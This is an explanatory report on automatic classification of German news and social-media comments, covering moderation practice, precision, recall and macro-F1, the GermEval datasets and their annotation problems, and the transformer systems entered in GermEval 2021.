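# Automatic detection of toxic and fact-claiming comments in German: how the classifiers work and where they fail

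## What are these classifiers for, and how are they judged?

Comment classifiers are programs that sort reader comments on news sites and social media pages. A classifier uses a comment's text to estimate whether it belongs to a category that matters to the people who run the discussion. Most research on German comments has focused on detecting "offensive" or "toxic" ones, variously defined. A smaller part has focused on finding comments worth highlighting, or comments with factual claims that may need checking.

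The demand for these classifiers comes from the volume of comments. Readers of the Viennese daily Der Standard posted more than 9.5 million comments in 2017, with up to 200 arriving in a minute, according to Schabus and Skowron's *Academic-Industrial Perspective on the Development and Deployment of a Moderation System*. *The Management of Uncivil and Hateful User Comments in Austrian News Media* (2023) reports, from interviews in 2019, that the newspaper's moderation team had about 15 people and was the largest in the country. A team of that size would have had to read about 1,700 comments per person every day, including weekends, to cover the 2017 total.

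### What a comment moderator decides

Moderators, whom newsrooms usually call community managers, make the basic decision of whether a comment stays on the page. They check it against the house rules, which cover more than rudeness. Der Standard also moderates for relevance, spam, personal data and legal compliance, according to *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments* (Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues, 2025). Moderators can also warn or block the writer, answer a question, or display a good comment more prominently. *Mehr als Moderation* (2025), a position paper from the German media professionals' network Neue deutsche Medienmacher*innen, adds research and fact-checking to the job and describes teams too small to do it.

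A newsroom can moderate a comment before or after the public sees it. *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, by Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues, reports that a community manager at the Rheinische Post, a Düsseldorf daily, checks every comment before it appears. This pre-moderation keeps insults off the page but makes every writer wait for a member of staff. When *The Moral Gatekeeper*, by Boberg, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues (2018), analysed Spiegel Online's forum, the site relied mostly on post-moderation, publishing comments first and removing some later. This lets the conversation run, but some readers see comments that moderators later take down.

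At many Austrian outlets, software searched each incoming comment for listed words and phrases and held back any match until a person released it. Moderators tried to read the rest as time allowed. Persistent offenders learned to avoid the listed wording.

A deeper weakness of word lists is that they capture badly what moderators judge. Boberg and colleagues had all 673,361 comments submitted to Spiegel Online over about six months of 2016 and 2017, including the 35% that moderators rejected. Swear words alone did not get a comment blocked; they counted against it mainly in connection with politically sensitive topics. The rejection rate was also far above the roughly 4% that Der Standard reported to the Austrian interviewers, or the 15 to 20% at the regional Kleine Zeitung. Such gaps reflect different rules and staffing as well as different readers, so a deletion rate is not a reliable measure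 of how much abuse a forum receives.

### From labelled examples to a decision

The usual alternative to a word list is supervised classification, in which a program learns from examples that people have already judged. An obscenity filter would let through this invented comment because it contains no swear word: "Der Minister kann nicht bis drei zählen, und ihr Clowns wählt ihn wieder" ("The minister can't count to three, and you clowns vote for him again").

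To build a classifier for toxic comments, researchers first ask people to label several thousand comments as toxic or not toxic. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model, in recent work usually a transformer (a type of neural network), until its outputs are close to the human labels. After training, the model gives any new comment a score between 0 and 1. The system flags comments that score above a threshold chosen by the newsroom. If the comment about the minister scores 0.81, the system flags it with a threshold of 0.5 but not with a threshold of 0.9.

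One can read the score as a probability only after checking that, for example, about 80% of comments scored around 0.8 are toxic by the annotators' standard.

Sites must separately choose what happens to a flagged comment. If the flag only sends the comment to a moderator, a mistake wastes a few seconds of that person's time and perhaps delays publication. If the system acts by itself, the same mistake removes an acceptable comment, possibly without any member of staff seeing it. Schabus and Skowron built a system of the first kind for Der Standard, a dashboard in which moderators search, filter and sort comments by predicted category to find the discussions that need their attention. Krejca and colleagues train their models to decide whether a comment should stay online or be removed, and argue that automating the straightforward cases would spare moderators some of the distressing material.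 An intermediate option, used with the Austrian word filters, is to hide a comment from the public until a person decides whether to publish it.

In all of these arrangements the comments that the classifier misses stay up until a moderator or a reader notices them.

### Counting the errors

To judge a classifier, researchers run it on comments that it has not seen in training and compare its flags with the human labels. Here is an invented test with 100 comments:

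| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, according to the annotators | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable, according to the annotators | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Suppose 20 of 100 comments are toxic, and a classifier flags 25 comments, 15 of which are toxic. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier flagged, 15 of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier wrongly flagged, 10 of 80, or 12.5%. The base rate is the share of all comments that are toxic, 20 of 100, or 20%.

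Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 10 mistakes. A moderator reviewing the flagged comments notices precision, because 40% of those comments are harmless. Someone who writes acceptable comments cares about the false positive rate, which is how often such comments are flagged. Changing the threshold changes all of these figures except the base rate. Raising it reduces the number of flags and usually improves precision, but never improves recall.

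A classifier's precision depends on the base rate, the share of comments that are toxic. Suppose the same classifier, with its recall of 75% and false positive rate of 12.5%, is used in a calmer forum where only 5% of comments are toxic. Among 1,000 comments, it finds about 38 of the 50 toxic ones and wrongly flags about 119 of the 950 others. Precision drops from 60% to 24%, although the classifier is no worse. This is a practical problem because researchers often add extra toxic examples to their data to have enough for training. Schabus and Skowron warn that the proportions in their labelled data may therefore not match those in the live forum. They add that time saved on a well-defined moderation task is a better measure of a tool's usefulness to moderators than the standard scores.

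Those standard scores exist for a good reason all the same. The obvious measure, accuracy, is the share of all comments that the classifier got right: 85% in the table. But a program that never flags anything would reach 80% on the same comments while finding no toxic comment at all. The German competitions therefore rank systems by macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight however rare it is. Risch, Stoll and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the GermEval 2021 Shared Task*, calculate it as

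$$F_1 = \frac{2\bar{P}\bar{R}}{\bar{P}+\bar{R}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average of the precision for each class and $\bar{R}$ the average of the recall for each class. In the table, precision is 60% for the toxic class and 93.3% for the acceptable class (70 of the 75 comments that passed), which averages 76.7%. Recall is 75% and 87.5%, on average 81.25%. Macro-F1 comes to 78.9, on the scale of 0 to 100 that the German competitions use. The program that never flags anything gets 44.4. (Other researchers compute an F1 score for each class and then average those, which here gives 78.5, so a difference of a few tenths between two papers may come from the formula alone.)

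All of these numbers treat the annotators' labels as the truth. Whether annotators agree with one another is a question for Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

An alpha of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If two annotators each call 20 of 100 comments toxic and disagree on 16, they agree on 84% of the comments, but alpha is only about 0.5, because two people each choosing 20 comments at random would disagree on about 32. Real values can be much lower. Assenmacher and colleagues had five crowdworkers judge each of 85,000 comments from the Rheinische Post and measured an alpha of 0.19.

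### Toxic, uncivil, hateful, illegal

Some of that disagreement comes from the terms themselves. Incivility is a matter of tone, such as vulgarity, rudeness or needless disrespect. Toxicity has no settled definition. In GermEval 2021, a comment counted as toxic if it had at least one uncivil feature, such as an insult, discrimination, sarcasm or repeated capitals. Hate speech attacks people for belonging to a group, defined by origin, religion or sex for instance, and a writer can do that in polite German. Whether a comment is illegal depends on the wording of a statute. *The Management of Uncivil and Hateful User Comments in Austrian News Media* notes that incitement to hatred is a crime in Austria, but that many distasteful comments fall short of it, often because the intent is missing or ambiguous. The invented comment about the minister and his voters is uncivil, and toxic by the 2021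 definition, but not hate speech. Moderators also delete spam and off-topic remarks that offend nobody, so deletion is a different label again. A classifier trained on one of these labels has not learned the others, and its scores are weak evidence of how well it would detect them.

### German datasets up to 2021

The early German datasets each defined these categories differently. Schabus, Skowron and Trapp (2017), in *One Million Posts*, published a million unlabelled comments from the newspaper Der Standard and 11,773 that its moderators had labelled. The moderators chose the categories to suit their work. They wanted to find negative sentiment (to step in before a discussion escalated), off-topic posts, inappropriate language and discrimination. They also wanted to find feedback to the newsroom that called for a reply, personal stories, and posts that backed a view with arguments. Three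 moderators labelled the same 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and their agreement was between 0.3 and 0.6 by Cohen's kappa, a measure related to alpha that compares two annotators.

Classifiers at the time were better at detecting welcome kinds of comments than unwelcome ones. The best F1 score for the category itself was 0.71 for personal stories and 0.61 for arguments, compared with 0.22 for inappropriate language and 0.18 for discrimination. Schabus and colleagues point to the number of examples as an explanation. The moderators had found 1,625 personal stories but only 282 discriminatory posts.

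The next datasets came from GermEval, a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same German-language task and the organisers score them on the same hidden test data. In 2018 the task was to detect offensive tweets. *Overview of the GermEval 2018 Shared Task* (Wiegand, Siegel and Ruppenhofer, 2018) describes a dataset of 8,541 tweets, each labelled as harmless or as one of three kinds of offence: profanity aimed at no one, insults against a person, and abuse, which degrades someone as a representative of a group or describes them as less than human. A random sample would have contained too few offensive tweets, so the organisers drew on the timelines of about 100 users, many of whom regularly posted offensive material.

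That choice created two ways for a classifier to score well without detecting offence. First, the names Merkel and Maas (the chancellor and a minister) and the word for refugees appeared almost only in offensive tweets, so a classifier could have treated those words as offensive in themselves. The organisers added more tweets containing the same words to break the link. Second, a classifier could have recognised a writer's style instead of the offence, so the organisers kept each user's tweets entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. They found that scores would otherwise have been about 7 points higher.

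The best system at deciding whether a text was offensive reached a macro-F1 of 76.77 using only traditional machine learning. A different team, using neural networks, won the task of sorting texts into four categories with a macro-F1 of 52.71. The leading systems mostly found offensive texts that contained telltale words and missed most of those that didn't.

To address that weakness, the organisers added 7,025 tweets and a new task, telling explicit offence from implicit, in 2019 (Struß, Siegel and colleagues, 2019, *Overview of GermEval Task 2, 2019 Shared Task*). The new tweets included material from the extreme left and on antisemitism as well as from the extreme right. One example of implicit offence suggests that the target's childhood swing hung too close to the wall. The best F1 score for recognising the implicit class was 53.93. The winner at classifying tweets as offensive or not,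 an early transformer system, reached 76.95. When the organisers retrained the 2018 winner on the enlarged data, it scored within half a point of that, so a year of new methods had improved results very little on this task.

GermEval 2021 used a new source, 4,188 comments from the Facebook page of a German political talk show, and widened the classification to three separate yes-or-no tasks: toxic, engaging and fact-claiming. Risch and colleagues added the engaging task because moderators wanted to find respectful, well-argued comments and make them more visible. They added the fact-claiming task because platforms under pressure over misinformation needed a first sorting of comments for people to check; it did not cover whether the claims were true. Der Standard's 2017 categories already reflected the wish to highlight good comments, but tools for doing so have lagged. *Governing the “Third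 Half of the Internet”*, a study of human and AI-assisted moderation, finds that newsrooms still use AI mainly to keep toxic comments out.

Later competitions have used other labels. GermEval's list of past tasks includes a 2024 task on sexism in German-language news forums and 2025 tasks on harmful content on social media and on "Flausch-Erkennung", the detection of warm, supportive comments.

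## Who decided which comments were toxic, engaging or fact-claiming?

A small group of trained annotators, at least some of whom were student assistants, labelled the comments in GermEval 2021. Four people labelled the training comments and six the test comments, following a codebook by communication researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf. *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* (2021), by one of the competing teams, describes the engaging comments as ones that moderators had annotated as highly relevant, but Risch and colleagues mention no moderators among the annotators. The annotators' decisions still matter because the dataset remains a benchmark. Leitner and Rehm (2025) used all three labels to test large language models in *Exploring the Limits of LLMs for German Text Classification*.

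### Comments from two different years

Viewers of a political talk show on national public television wrote the 4,188 Facebook comments about the topic of an episode, the guests' positions and performance, and the programme itself. The 3,244 training comments date from January to July 2019, although the competition's website (GermEval, 2021) gives February as the starting month. The 944 test comments date from September to December 2020. Most comments are short. In *FHAC at GermEval 2021*, Bornheim, Grieger and Bialonski (2021) found only 49 training comments longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). They also found 18 duplicates.

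The organisers took the test comments from later episodes than the training comments, since a newsroom needs a classifier that works on future debates. If they had drawn the test set at random from all the comments, comments from the same discussion would have landed in both sets, and a classifier could have scored well by recognising the vocabulary of one debate. Using later episodes made the test harder. Schaefer and Stede (2021), in *UPAppliedCL at GermEval 2021*, built a system for engaging comments that reached a macro-F1 of 77.5 on comments held back from the 2019 data but only 68.9 on the official test set. They attributed the drop to the change of topics. By late 2020 viewers were discussing the pandemic and the contest between Trump and Biden.

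Risch and colleagues think a classifier is unlikely to benefit from recognising individual writers, a risk the 2018 organisers had guarded against. Their reasons are that different people comment on different episodes and that the training data include 157 especially active users in 141 threads. Other researchers cannot check this because the release contains no user information. Placeholders replace links to users, the show and its presenter.

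The annotators had more information than the classifiers do. They knew the topic of the discussion and the user ID behind each comment, and they learned some of how the conversation went as they worked. Gémes and Recski (2021) add in *TUW-Inf at GermEval2021* that the annotators could see fragments of the posts to which viewers were replying. The organisers left these fragments out of the release to protect privacy, so a classifier sometimes has to reproduce a judgement without the information behind it. How often this matters in the talk show data is unknown, but missing context can be a common problem. In *Digital Guardians* (2025), four annotators rechecked 91 German newspaper comments and marked between 18 and 45 of them as lacking the context for a judgement.

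### One feature is enough

The annotators checked each comment for specific features and applied the main label if they found at least one. The table shows the share of comments in which they found each feature. The test figures cover 1,092 comments, including 148 that the organisers later removed. Alpha is the agreement measure from the previous section.

| Label or feature | What the annotators looked for | Training | Test | Alpha, training | Alpha, test |
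|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toxic** | any of the seven features below | 34.5% | 46.2% | | |
| Screaming | all-caps used at least twice | 5.0% | 9.2% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Vulgar language | obscene, foul or boorish wording | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Insults | swear words, derogatory statements | 6.3% | 7.2% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sarcasm | ruthless, biting mockery | 12.9% | 27.0% | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Discrimination | sweeping condemnation of entire groups | 3.2% | 13.3% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
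| Discrediting | attempts to undermine the credibility of people, groups or ideas | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.83 | none |
| Accusation of lying | suggestions that ideas, plans, actions or policies are dishonest | 4.1% | 6.9% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| **Engaging** | any of the seven features below | 26.6% | 26.8% | | |
| Argument | reasons for or against a claim | 15.5% | 18.0% | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Additional information | outside information cited for an opinion | 5.6% | 3.4% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
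| Personal experience | own experiences or values cited for an opinion | 3.8% | 2.3% | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Proposed solution | constructive, realistic, democratic proposals | 2.7% | 5.3% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Empathy | a serious attempt to understand a view or feeling | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Mutual respect | credit or praise for qualities or achievements | 1.7% | 2.2% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Polite salutation | polite language, such as a greeting | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
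| **Fact-claiming** | either of the two features below | 34.0% | 32.3% | | |
| Assertion of facts | statements presented as true that someone could check | 31.2% | 31.4% | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Provision of evidence | outside information cited for an opinion | 5.6% | 3.4% | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The toxic features combine two ideas from communication research. Some are breaches of politeness, such as swearing. Others are breaches of the norms of democratic debate, such as denying that an opponent can be trusted. (Risch and colleagues also mention threats of violence in their description of the class, but give no count for them.)

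Because one feature is enough to make a comment toxic, the class is very mixed, and the yes-or-no label doesn't show how severe a comment is. An otherwise friendly comment with two words in capitals gets the same label as one that condemns an entire religion. So does a viewer's comment that calls a pension policy a deception, which is an ordinary thing to say about politics and may be correct. Anke Stoll, one of the organisers, notes in her dissertation, *Machine Learning for the Automated Content Analysis of Incivility in Online Discussions* (2023), that people perceive some forms of incivility as more severe than others.

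The mix of toxic comments also affects what a classifier can learn. Of the 1,122 toxic training comments, 419 (37%) contain sarcasm, 163 contain repeated capitals, and only 104 (9%) contain discrimination. A classifier could miss most of the discrimination and still do well on the toxic class as a whole.

A classifier could also do fairly well on some comments by looking at typography. Gémes and Recski wrote a rule that flags any comment with at least two all-caps words of four letters or more. On 811 comments held back from the training data, 91% of the comments it flagged were toxic, but it found only 4% of the toxic comments. Haak and Engelmann (2021), in *IRCologne at GermEval 2021*, tried a similar rule for three exclamation marks in a row, which the published definitions don't mention. That rule was right 95.7% of the time.

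A comment counts as "engaging" here if it has qualities valued in theories of deliberation, which is reasoned and respectful discussion among equals. The name is slightly misleading because in earlier work it meant that a comment had drawn replies or likes, and here nobody measured whether other viewers responded. More than half of the engaging training comments (506 of 865) contain an argument, but a comment could also qualify with just a polite greeting.

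A comment can have any combination of the three labels, or none. Morgan, Ranasinghe and Zampieri (2021), in *WLV-RIT at GermEval 2021*, counted the combinations in the training data and found 1,074 comments with no label and 786 with more than one. About a quarter of the engaging comments, 223 in all, are also toxic. A news site that automatically displayed every engaging comment more prominently would promote these too.

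The engaging and fact-claiming labels overlap the most, with 537 comments in common. Bornheim and colleagues suggest that the two classes may be correlated and that a model could exploit this. Part of the correlation comes from the codebook, which counts "additional information" towards the engaging label and "provision of evidence" towards the fact-claiming one, although the two categories have the same definition, counts and alphas. Each of the 184 training comments that cite outside information therefore gets both labels, which accounts for about a third of the overlap.

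The organisers released only the three main labels. Each row of the public file contains a number, the text of the comment and a zero or one for each label. Researchers therefore cannot use the file to train a classifier for discrimination alone, or to check whether most of the comments a classifier misses are sarcastic. A newsroom that tolerates mockery but removes insults cannot adapt the labels to its rules. The annotation guidelines are available only on request.

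The GermEval annotators could have used a finer scale. Lena Wilms, Dominique Heinbach and Marc Ziegele, who wrote the GermEval guidelines, also wrote a codebook for comments on a German citizens' platform about the future of public broadcasting. Heinbach (2022) reports in *Explicit civility (Online Discussions/Discussion Quality)* that annotators of those comments graded features of respect, including polite greetings and praise, on four levels from "clearly not present" to "clearly present".

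### Some labelled comments

Risch and colleagues give this example of a toxic comment: "Na, welchem tech riesen hat er seine Eier verkauft..?" ("So, which tech giant did he sell his balls to..?"). It is vulgar and mocking, and it suggests that the man has been bought, so at least three features could have led to the label. Anger alone does not make a comment toxic, since their example of a non-toxic comment expresses anger that nobody listens to schoolgirls.

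A comment can be labelled engaging even if it has little substance. In *The Lou Dataset*, Waldis, Birrer and colleagues (2024) reworded some of the test comments in gender-fair German to see whether classifiers would change their decisions. One of these comments says that Trump has a good chance of winning because his competition is so weak. It is labelled engaging, but neither toxic nor fact-claiming. Presumably the "because" clause counted as an argument, and the prediction didn't count as a factual claim since it is hard to check before the votes are counted.

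Other labels are harder to understand. Morgan and colleagues print a comment telling another user "du hast das Thema im Kern nicht verstanden" ("you have fundamentally misunderstood the topic"), which was labelled only as fact-claiming. Another comment calls the far-right party AfD as much a neoliberal and capitalist destroyer of the homeland as five other parties. It was labelled toxic but not fact-claiming. Both comments present a harsh judgement as a fact, and it is not obvious why only the first was labelled fact-claiming.

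Labels that depend on sarcasm are the hardest to understand without the original discussion. Gémes and Recski looked at test comments labelled toxic, including "DANKE Carla super weiter so" ("THANKS Carla great keep it up") and a message from someone who wishes President Trump luck and would vote for him. They can only suppose that the annotators took both as sarcastic. Yet "Schnell viel Blödsinn reden…" ("Quickly talk a lot of nonsense…") is labelled non-toxic. The missing post fragments might explain such cases, or another group of annotators might have read the comments differently.

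The competition's website labels one comment inconsistently. It gives a comment claiming that many children have found their mothers to be at third-grade level at best as an example of one that is *not* engaging. On the same page, a sample of the data format labels that comment engaging and not toxic, though the sample may be only an illustration.

### How reliable are the labels?

The annotators agreed well by the usual standards of content analysis. Alpha is between 0.7 and 0.9 for nearly every feature, far above the 0.19 that crowdworkers reached on comments from the Rheinische Post. Risch and colleagues attribute this agreement to intensive training and a codebook based on theory.

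These figures come from small samples of 105 comments for the training data and 123 for the test data. The samples are large enough to show broad agreement on a common feature such as factual assertions, but they provide little evidence about rare ones. If the sample of 105 resembled the whole training set, it contained about one comment with empathy and one with a polite salutation, so the perfect score for polite salutations could depend on a single comment. When only one comment in the sample has a feature, alpha is 1 if all four annotators spot it but 0.67 if one of them misses it.

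More importantly, Risch and colleagues give no alpha for the three main labels, which are what the classifiers learn. Readers cannot work it out from the alphas for the features. Two annotators who disagree about whether a jibe is sarcasm or an insult still agree that the comment is toxic, which would make agreement higher on the main label. But if one annotator sees sarcasm and the other sees nothing wrong, they disagree on the main label too, and this could happen with any of the seven features. Risch and colleagues also do not say how many people labelled each comment outside the two samples.

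Discrediting has no test alpha because only one person relabelled this feature throughout the test data, with no second set of labels to compare.

### The labels changed between 2019 and 2020

Some features became much more or less common between the 2019 comments and the test data. Sarcasm rose from 12.9% of comments to 27.0%, and discrimination from 3.2% to 13.3%. Discrediting fell from 11.0% to 2.4%, so the test data had 26 discrediting comments instead of the about 120 it would have had at the 2019 rate.

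Viewers may have written differently, since a pandemic and an American election could well produce more mockery and more hostility towards groups. The difference may also come from the annotators. A larger team labelled the second set, and alpha cannot show whether its members used the same standard as the first four people, because it measures agreement only within each team. Six annotators could agree closely with one another while all being quicker than the first four to call a comment sarcastic.

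The fall in discrediting looks more like a change in labelling, because one person redid the labels for that feature. Discrediting is also hard to separate from sarcasm. One toxic test comment tells another user, roughly, that they have a lot of opinion for so little knowledge, which both mocks them and attacks their credibility. Some comments that would have been labelled discrediting in 2019 may have been labelled only sarcastic in 2020. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a comment is toxic under either label, and the share of toxic comments rose from 34.5% to 46.2%. To separate the causes, someone would have to give the same annotators a mix of comments from both periods without telling them the dates.

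The organisers then removed 148 of the 1,092 test comments, which brought the toxic share down to 37.1%, close to that of the training data. They reasoned that supervised learning works better when the classes have similar proportions in training and testing. The shares of engaging and fact-claiming comments were already close to those in the training data and barely changed.

The published counts are slightly inconsistent. Only 148 comments left the dataset, but the number of toxic comments fell by 154, from 504 to 350, and the number of non-toxic comments rose by six. Either a few labels changed at the same time or one of the counts is wrong, and users of the data cannot tell which from the public file. The difference is too small to affect any ranking much.

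The removal matters more for realism, because it spared the competing systems most of the difficulty of coping with a change in the share of toxic comments. Risch and colleagues chose later episodes to create a "realistic use case", and in reality that share changes without warning. A classifier trained on data in which about 35% of comments are toxic tends to flag too few when the share rises to 46%.

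The removal could also lower a classifier's precision. The imaginary classifier from the previous section, with a recall of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5%, would have a precision of 84% on the original test set but 78% on the reduced one, because the base rate is lower there.

Matching the totals also did not make the toxic comments in the training and test sets similar. Risch and colleagues do not say how they chose the 148 comments they removed, or which features the remaining comments have. But even if all 148 were sarcastic, about 147 of the 350 remaining toxic test comments would be too. That is 42%, compared with 37% in training. If they chose among the toxic comments at random, the share is nearer 59%. Classifiers trained on the 2019 comments were therefore tested on toxic comments that were more often sarcastic.

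## How does a transformer learn the labels, and how well did it do?

The 3,244 training comments in GermEval 2021 are far too few to learn German from, so nearly every team took a transformer already trained on a large amount of ordinary text and used the labelled comments only to adapt it. The best systems reached a macro-F1 of 71.75 for toxic comments and 69.98 for engaging ones, compared with about 50 for flagging comments at random.

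### Learning German before the labels

The three leading teams on toxic comments all used GBERT or GELECTRA, two German models that the company deepset published in 2020. GBERT has the same design as Google's BERT. It was trained on Wikipedia, websites, legal documents and a collection of translations, according to *DFKI SLT at GermEval 2021* (Calizzano, Ostendorff and Rehm, 2021). During training, a program hid some of the words, the model estimated what they were, and the program adjusted the numbers inside the model to make the right words more likely next time. The program always hid whole words, because half of a German compound often makes the other half easy to guess.

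GELECTRA learned by detecting which words in a text a smaller network had replaced. In "Der Minister hat die Renten gekocht" ("The minister cooked the pensions"), for example, "gekocht" is easy to detect. This method has the advantage of providing feedback on every word in the text, whereas gap-filling provides it only on the hidden words.

Both exercises train the model to represent words in their context, though neither involves toxicity. Further training on the labelled comments can then adapt the model to a new task.

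### One comment, step by step

Take this invented comment: "Ihr Clowns habt den Rentenschwindel doch gewählt" ("You clowns voted for this pension swindle").

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 31,000 entries in GBERT and GELECTRA. Common words usually have their own entry. A rare compound like "Rentenschwindel" probably doesn't, so the tokenizer might split it into "Renten" and "schwindel", though real splits do not always follow the grammar. The tokenizer also puts a special marker before the first word. Some teams cleaned up the text beforehand. Bornheim and colleagues, who won the toxic task, rejoined words that writers had spaced out for emphasis, such as "A K T U E L L", because the tokenizer would otherwise have split them into single letters.

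The model then represents each piece as a list of numbers, called a vector. In the large versions of GBERT and GELECTRA each vector has 1,024 numbers. At the start, the vector for "schwindel" is the same in every comment, although the word can mean either a swindle or dizziness. Attention is the mechanism that lets the surrounding words change it. For each piece $i$, the model computes a weighted average of information from all the pieces $j$ in the comment:

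$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are three vectors that the model calculates from each piece's current vector, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$ and in $k$. The weight $a_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ and $k_j$ point in similar directions, and the weights for each piece add up to 1. If the weight from "schwindel" to "Renten" is large, the new vector for "schwindel" moves towards the financial meaning. The vector for "Clowns" can also take up information from "Ihr" ("you"), which distinguishes an insult from a remark about the circus. The large models repeat this in 24 layers, each with several sets of weights side by side.

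The marker in front of the comment takes part in all of this, so its vector at the end can serve as a summary of the whole text. A small set of new layers turns this summary vector $h$ into two scores, one for "toxic" and one for "not toxic". In the simplest version, which Morgan and colleagues used, there is a single layer:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The numbers in $W$ and $b$ start out random, and training adjusts them. The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the scores are 1.2 for toxic and −0.3 for not toxic, the probability of toxic is $e^{1.2}/(e^{1.2}+e^{-0.3})$, or 0.82.

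During training, the program compares this probability with the human label. The penalty, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. The loss is −ln 0.82, about 0.2, if the annotators labelled the comment toxic, and −ln 0.18, about 1.7, if they labelled it not toxic. The program then calculates how a small change to each number in the model would affect the loss, and adjusts each one slightly to lower it. Bornheim and colleagues did this for 24 comments at a time and went through the training data up to ten times. They held back a tenth of the comments and stopped early if the score on these failed to improve twice in a row, because a network this large can otherwise memorise a small dataset.

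The loss depends only on how well the model's prediction matches the label. If an annotator marked a comment as toxic because of sarcasm that is clear only in the original thread, training still pushes the model to predict "toxic" for those words, whatever else they could mean.

*Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* checks how reliable the predicted probabilities were in the team's first submission, which fed BERT vectors into a simpler classifier. The probabilities were overconfident in nearly every range. For engaging comments, the system's confidence differed from its accuracy by 6.9 percentage points on average.

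### What the teams added

The table shows the best macro-F1 that a selection of teams achieved on each task. A team's best scores on different tasks sometimes came from different runs. Risch and colleagues received 31 runs from twelve teams for toxic comments and 25 runs from nine teams for engaging ones.

| Team | Main idea | Toxic | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bornheim and colleagues | averaging many GBERT and GELECTRA models | 71.75 | 69.91 |
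| Gawron and Schmidt | ordinary fine-tuning of GELECTRA | 70.73 | 69.69 |
| Morgan and colleagues | one model for all three labels | 69.14 | 69.47 |
| Tran and Kruschwitz | a vote among different BERT models | 68.98 | 69.29 |
| Calizzano and colleagues | extra training data | 68.59 | |
| Gémes and Recski | BERT, with keyword rules for toxicity | 68.42 | 66.34 |
| *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* | BERT vectors plus hand-made features | 66.85 | 69.98 |
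| Always choosing the commoner class | | 38.62 | 42.26 |

**Averaging many models.** Fine-tuning a large network on a few thousand comments gives somewhat different results each time, partly because the final layers start with random numbers. Averaging the probabilities from several fine-tuned models cancels some of their mistakes if those mistakes differ, but it does not help with a comment that all the models misjudge.

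Bornheim and colleagues tested how many models are worth combining. They trained up to 100 GBERT and up to 100 GELECTRA models on each of five splits of the training data, then drew 1,000 random groups of every size and compared the average scores. Most of the improvement came from the first 15 models, with a little more after that. In groups of more than 30, using GBERT, GELECTRA or both made almost no difference. Their winning run on toxic comments averaged 30 models of each.

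Tran and Kruschwitz (2021), in *ur-iw-hnt at GermEval 2021*, combined their models by majority vote instead of averaging their probabilities. The two methods can disagree. If three models give a comment probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the system flags it, but in a vote the comment is not flagged because two of the three models are below 0.5. To their surprise, their best single model for toxicity was one trained on English tweets and given machine translations of the comments. It scored 68.32, against 66.08 for the better of their two German models, and a vote among seven models raised this only to 68.98.

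Averaging improves the score only modestly for the computation it requires. Gawron and Schmidt (2021), in *FH-SWF SG at GermEval 2021*, fine-tuned GELECTRA without averaging and came within about a point of the winner. A newsroom that copied the winning system would have to run 60 large models on every comment to gain that point.

**One model for three labels.** Morgan and colleagues gave a single transformer three sets of final layers and trained it on the average of the three losses. The idea is that the labels are related, so what the model learns about arguments and factual assertions might help it with toxicity. With GELECTRA, joint training raised the toxic score from about 62 to 69.14. (The paper gives these as scores on validation data, but the higher one matches the official test result exactly, so two of its tables are probably the wrong way round.)

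The seven-point gain from joint training may be due more to how the separately trained model was set up than to the benefits of sharing. Bornheim and colleagues compared joint and separate training in large ensembles and found no meaningful difference, and Gawron and Schmidt reached 70.73 with the same GELECTRA model without describing any joint training.

**Hand-made features.** The winning system for engaging comments had traditional classifiers vote on the label instead of fine-tuning a transformer. Its builders gave the classifiers vectors from a German BERT model, a summary of writing style, and 28 numbers describing each comment, such as its length, its share of exclamation marks, and its links and spelling mistakes. The style summary came from a network they had trained on 9.8 million comments from the newspaper Die Zeit to recognise whether two texts had the same author. This approach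 may suit engaging comments because a reasoned argument tends to differ in form from a one-line remark. However, the system beat Bornheim and colleagues by only 0.07 points, and it had scored about 75 on comments held back from the training data.

Gémes and Recski built a rule-based system so that a moderator could understand and correct its decisions. A moderator can delete a keyword that causes a false alarm, but can't remove a single mistake from a transformer this way. To find keywords, Gémes and Recski ranked words by how often each appeared in toxic comments, with a penalty of 100 points for each appearance in an acceptable one. They then edited the list by hand, because "Hamburg" and "fleissig" ("hard-working") ranked as high as "Dummheit" ("stupidity"). Both words had appeared by chance in several toxic comments and no acceptable ones. Most of the useful keywords came from the larger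 collections of tweets from 2018 and 2019.

On the test data, the rules alone found 21 of the 350 toxic comments. When added to BERT, they flagged 15 more comments, 10 of them correctly. The keywords also caused false alarms on comments that BERT wrongly flagged too. One acceptable comment welcomed freedom of opinion and asked what proposals a woman had made, and the rules flagged it because "Meinungsfreiheit" ("freedom of opinion") was on the keyword list.

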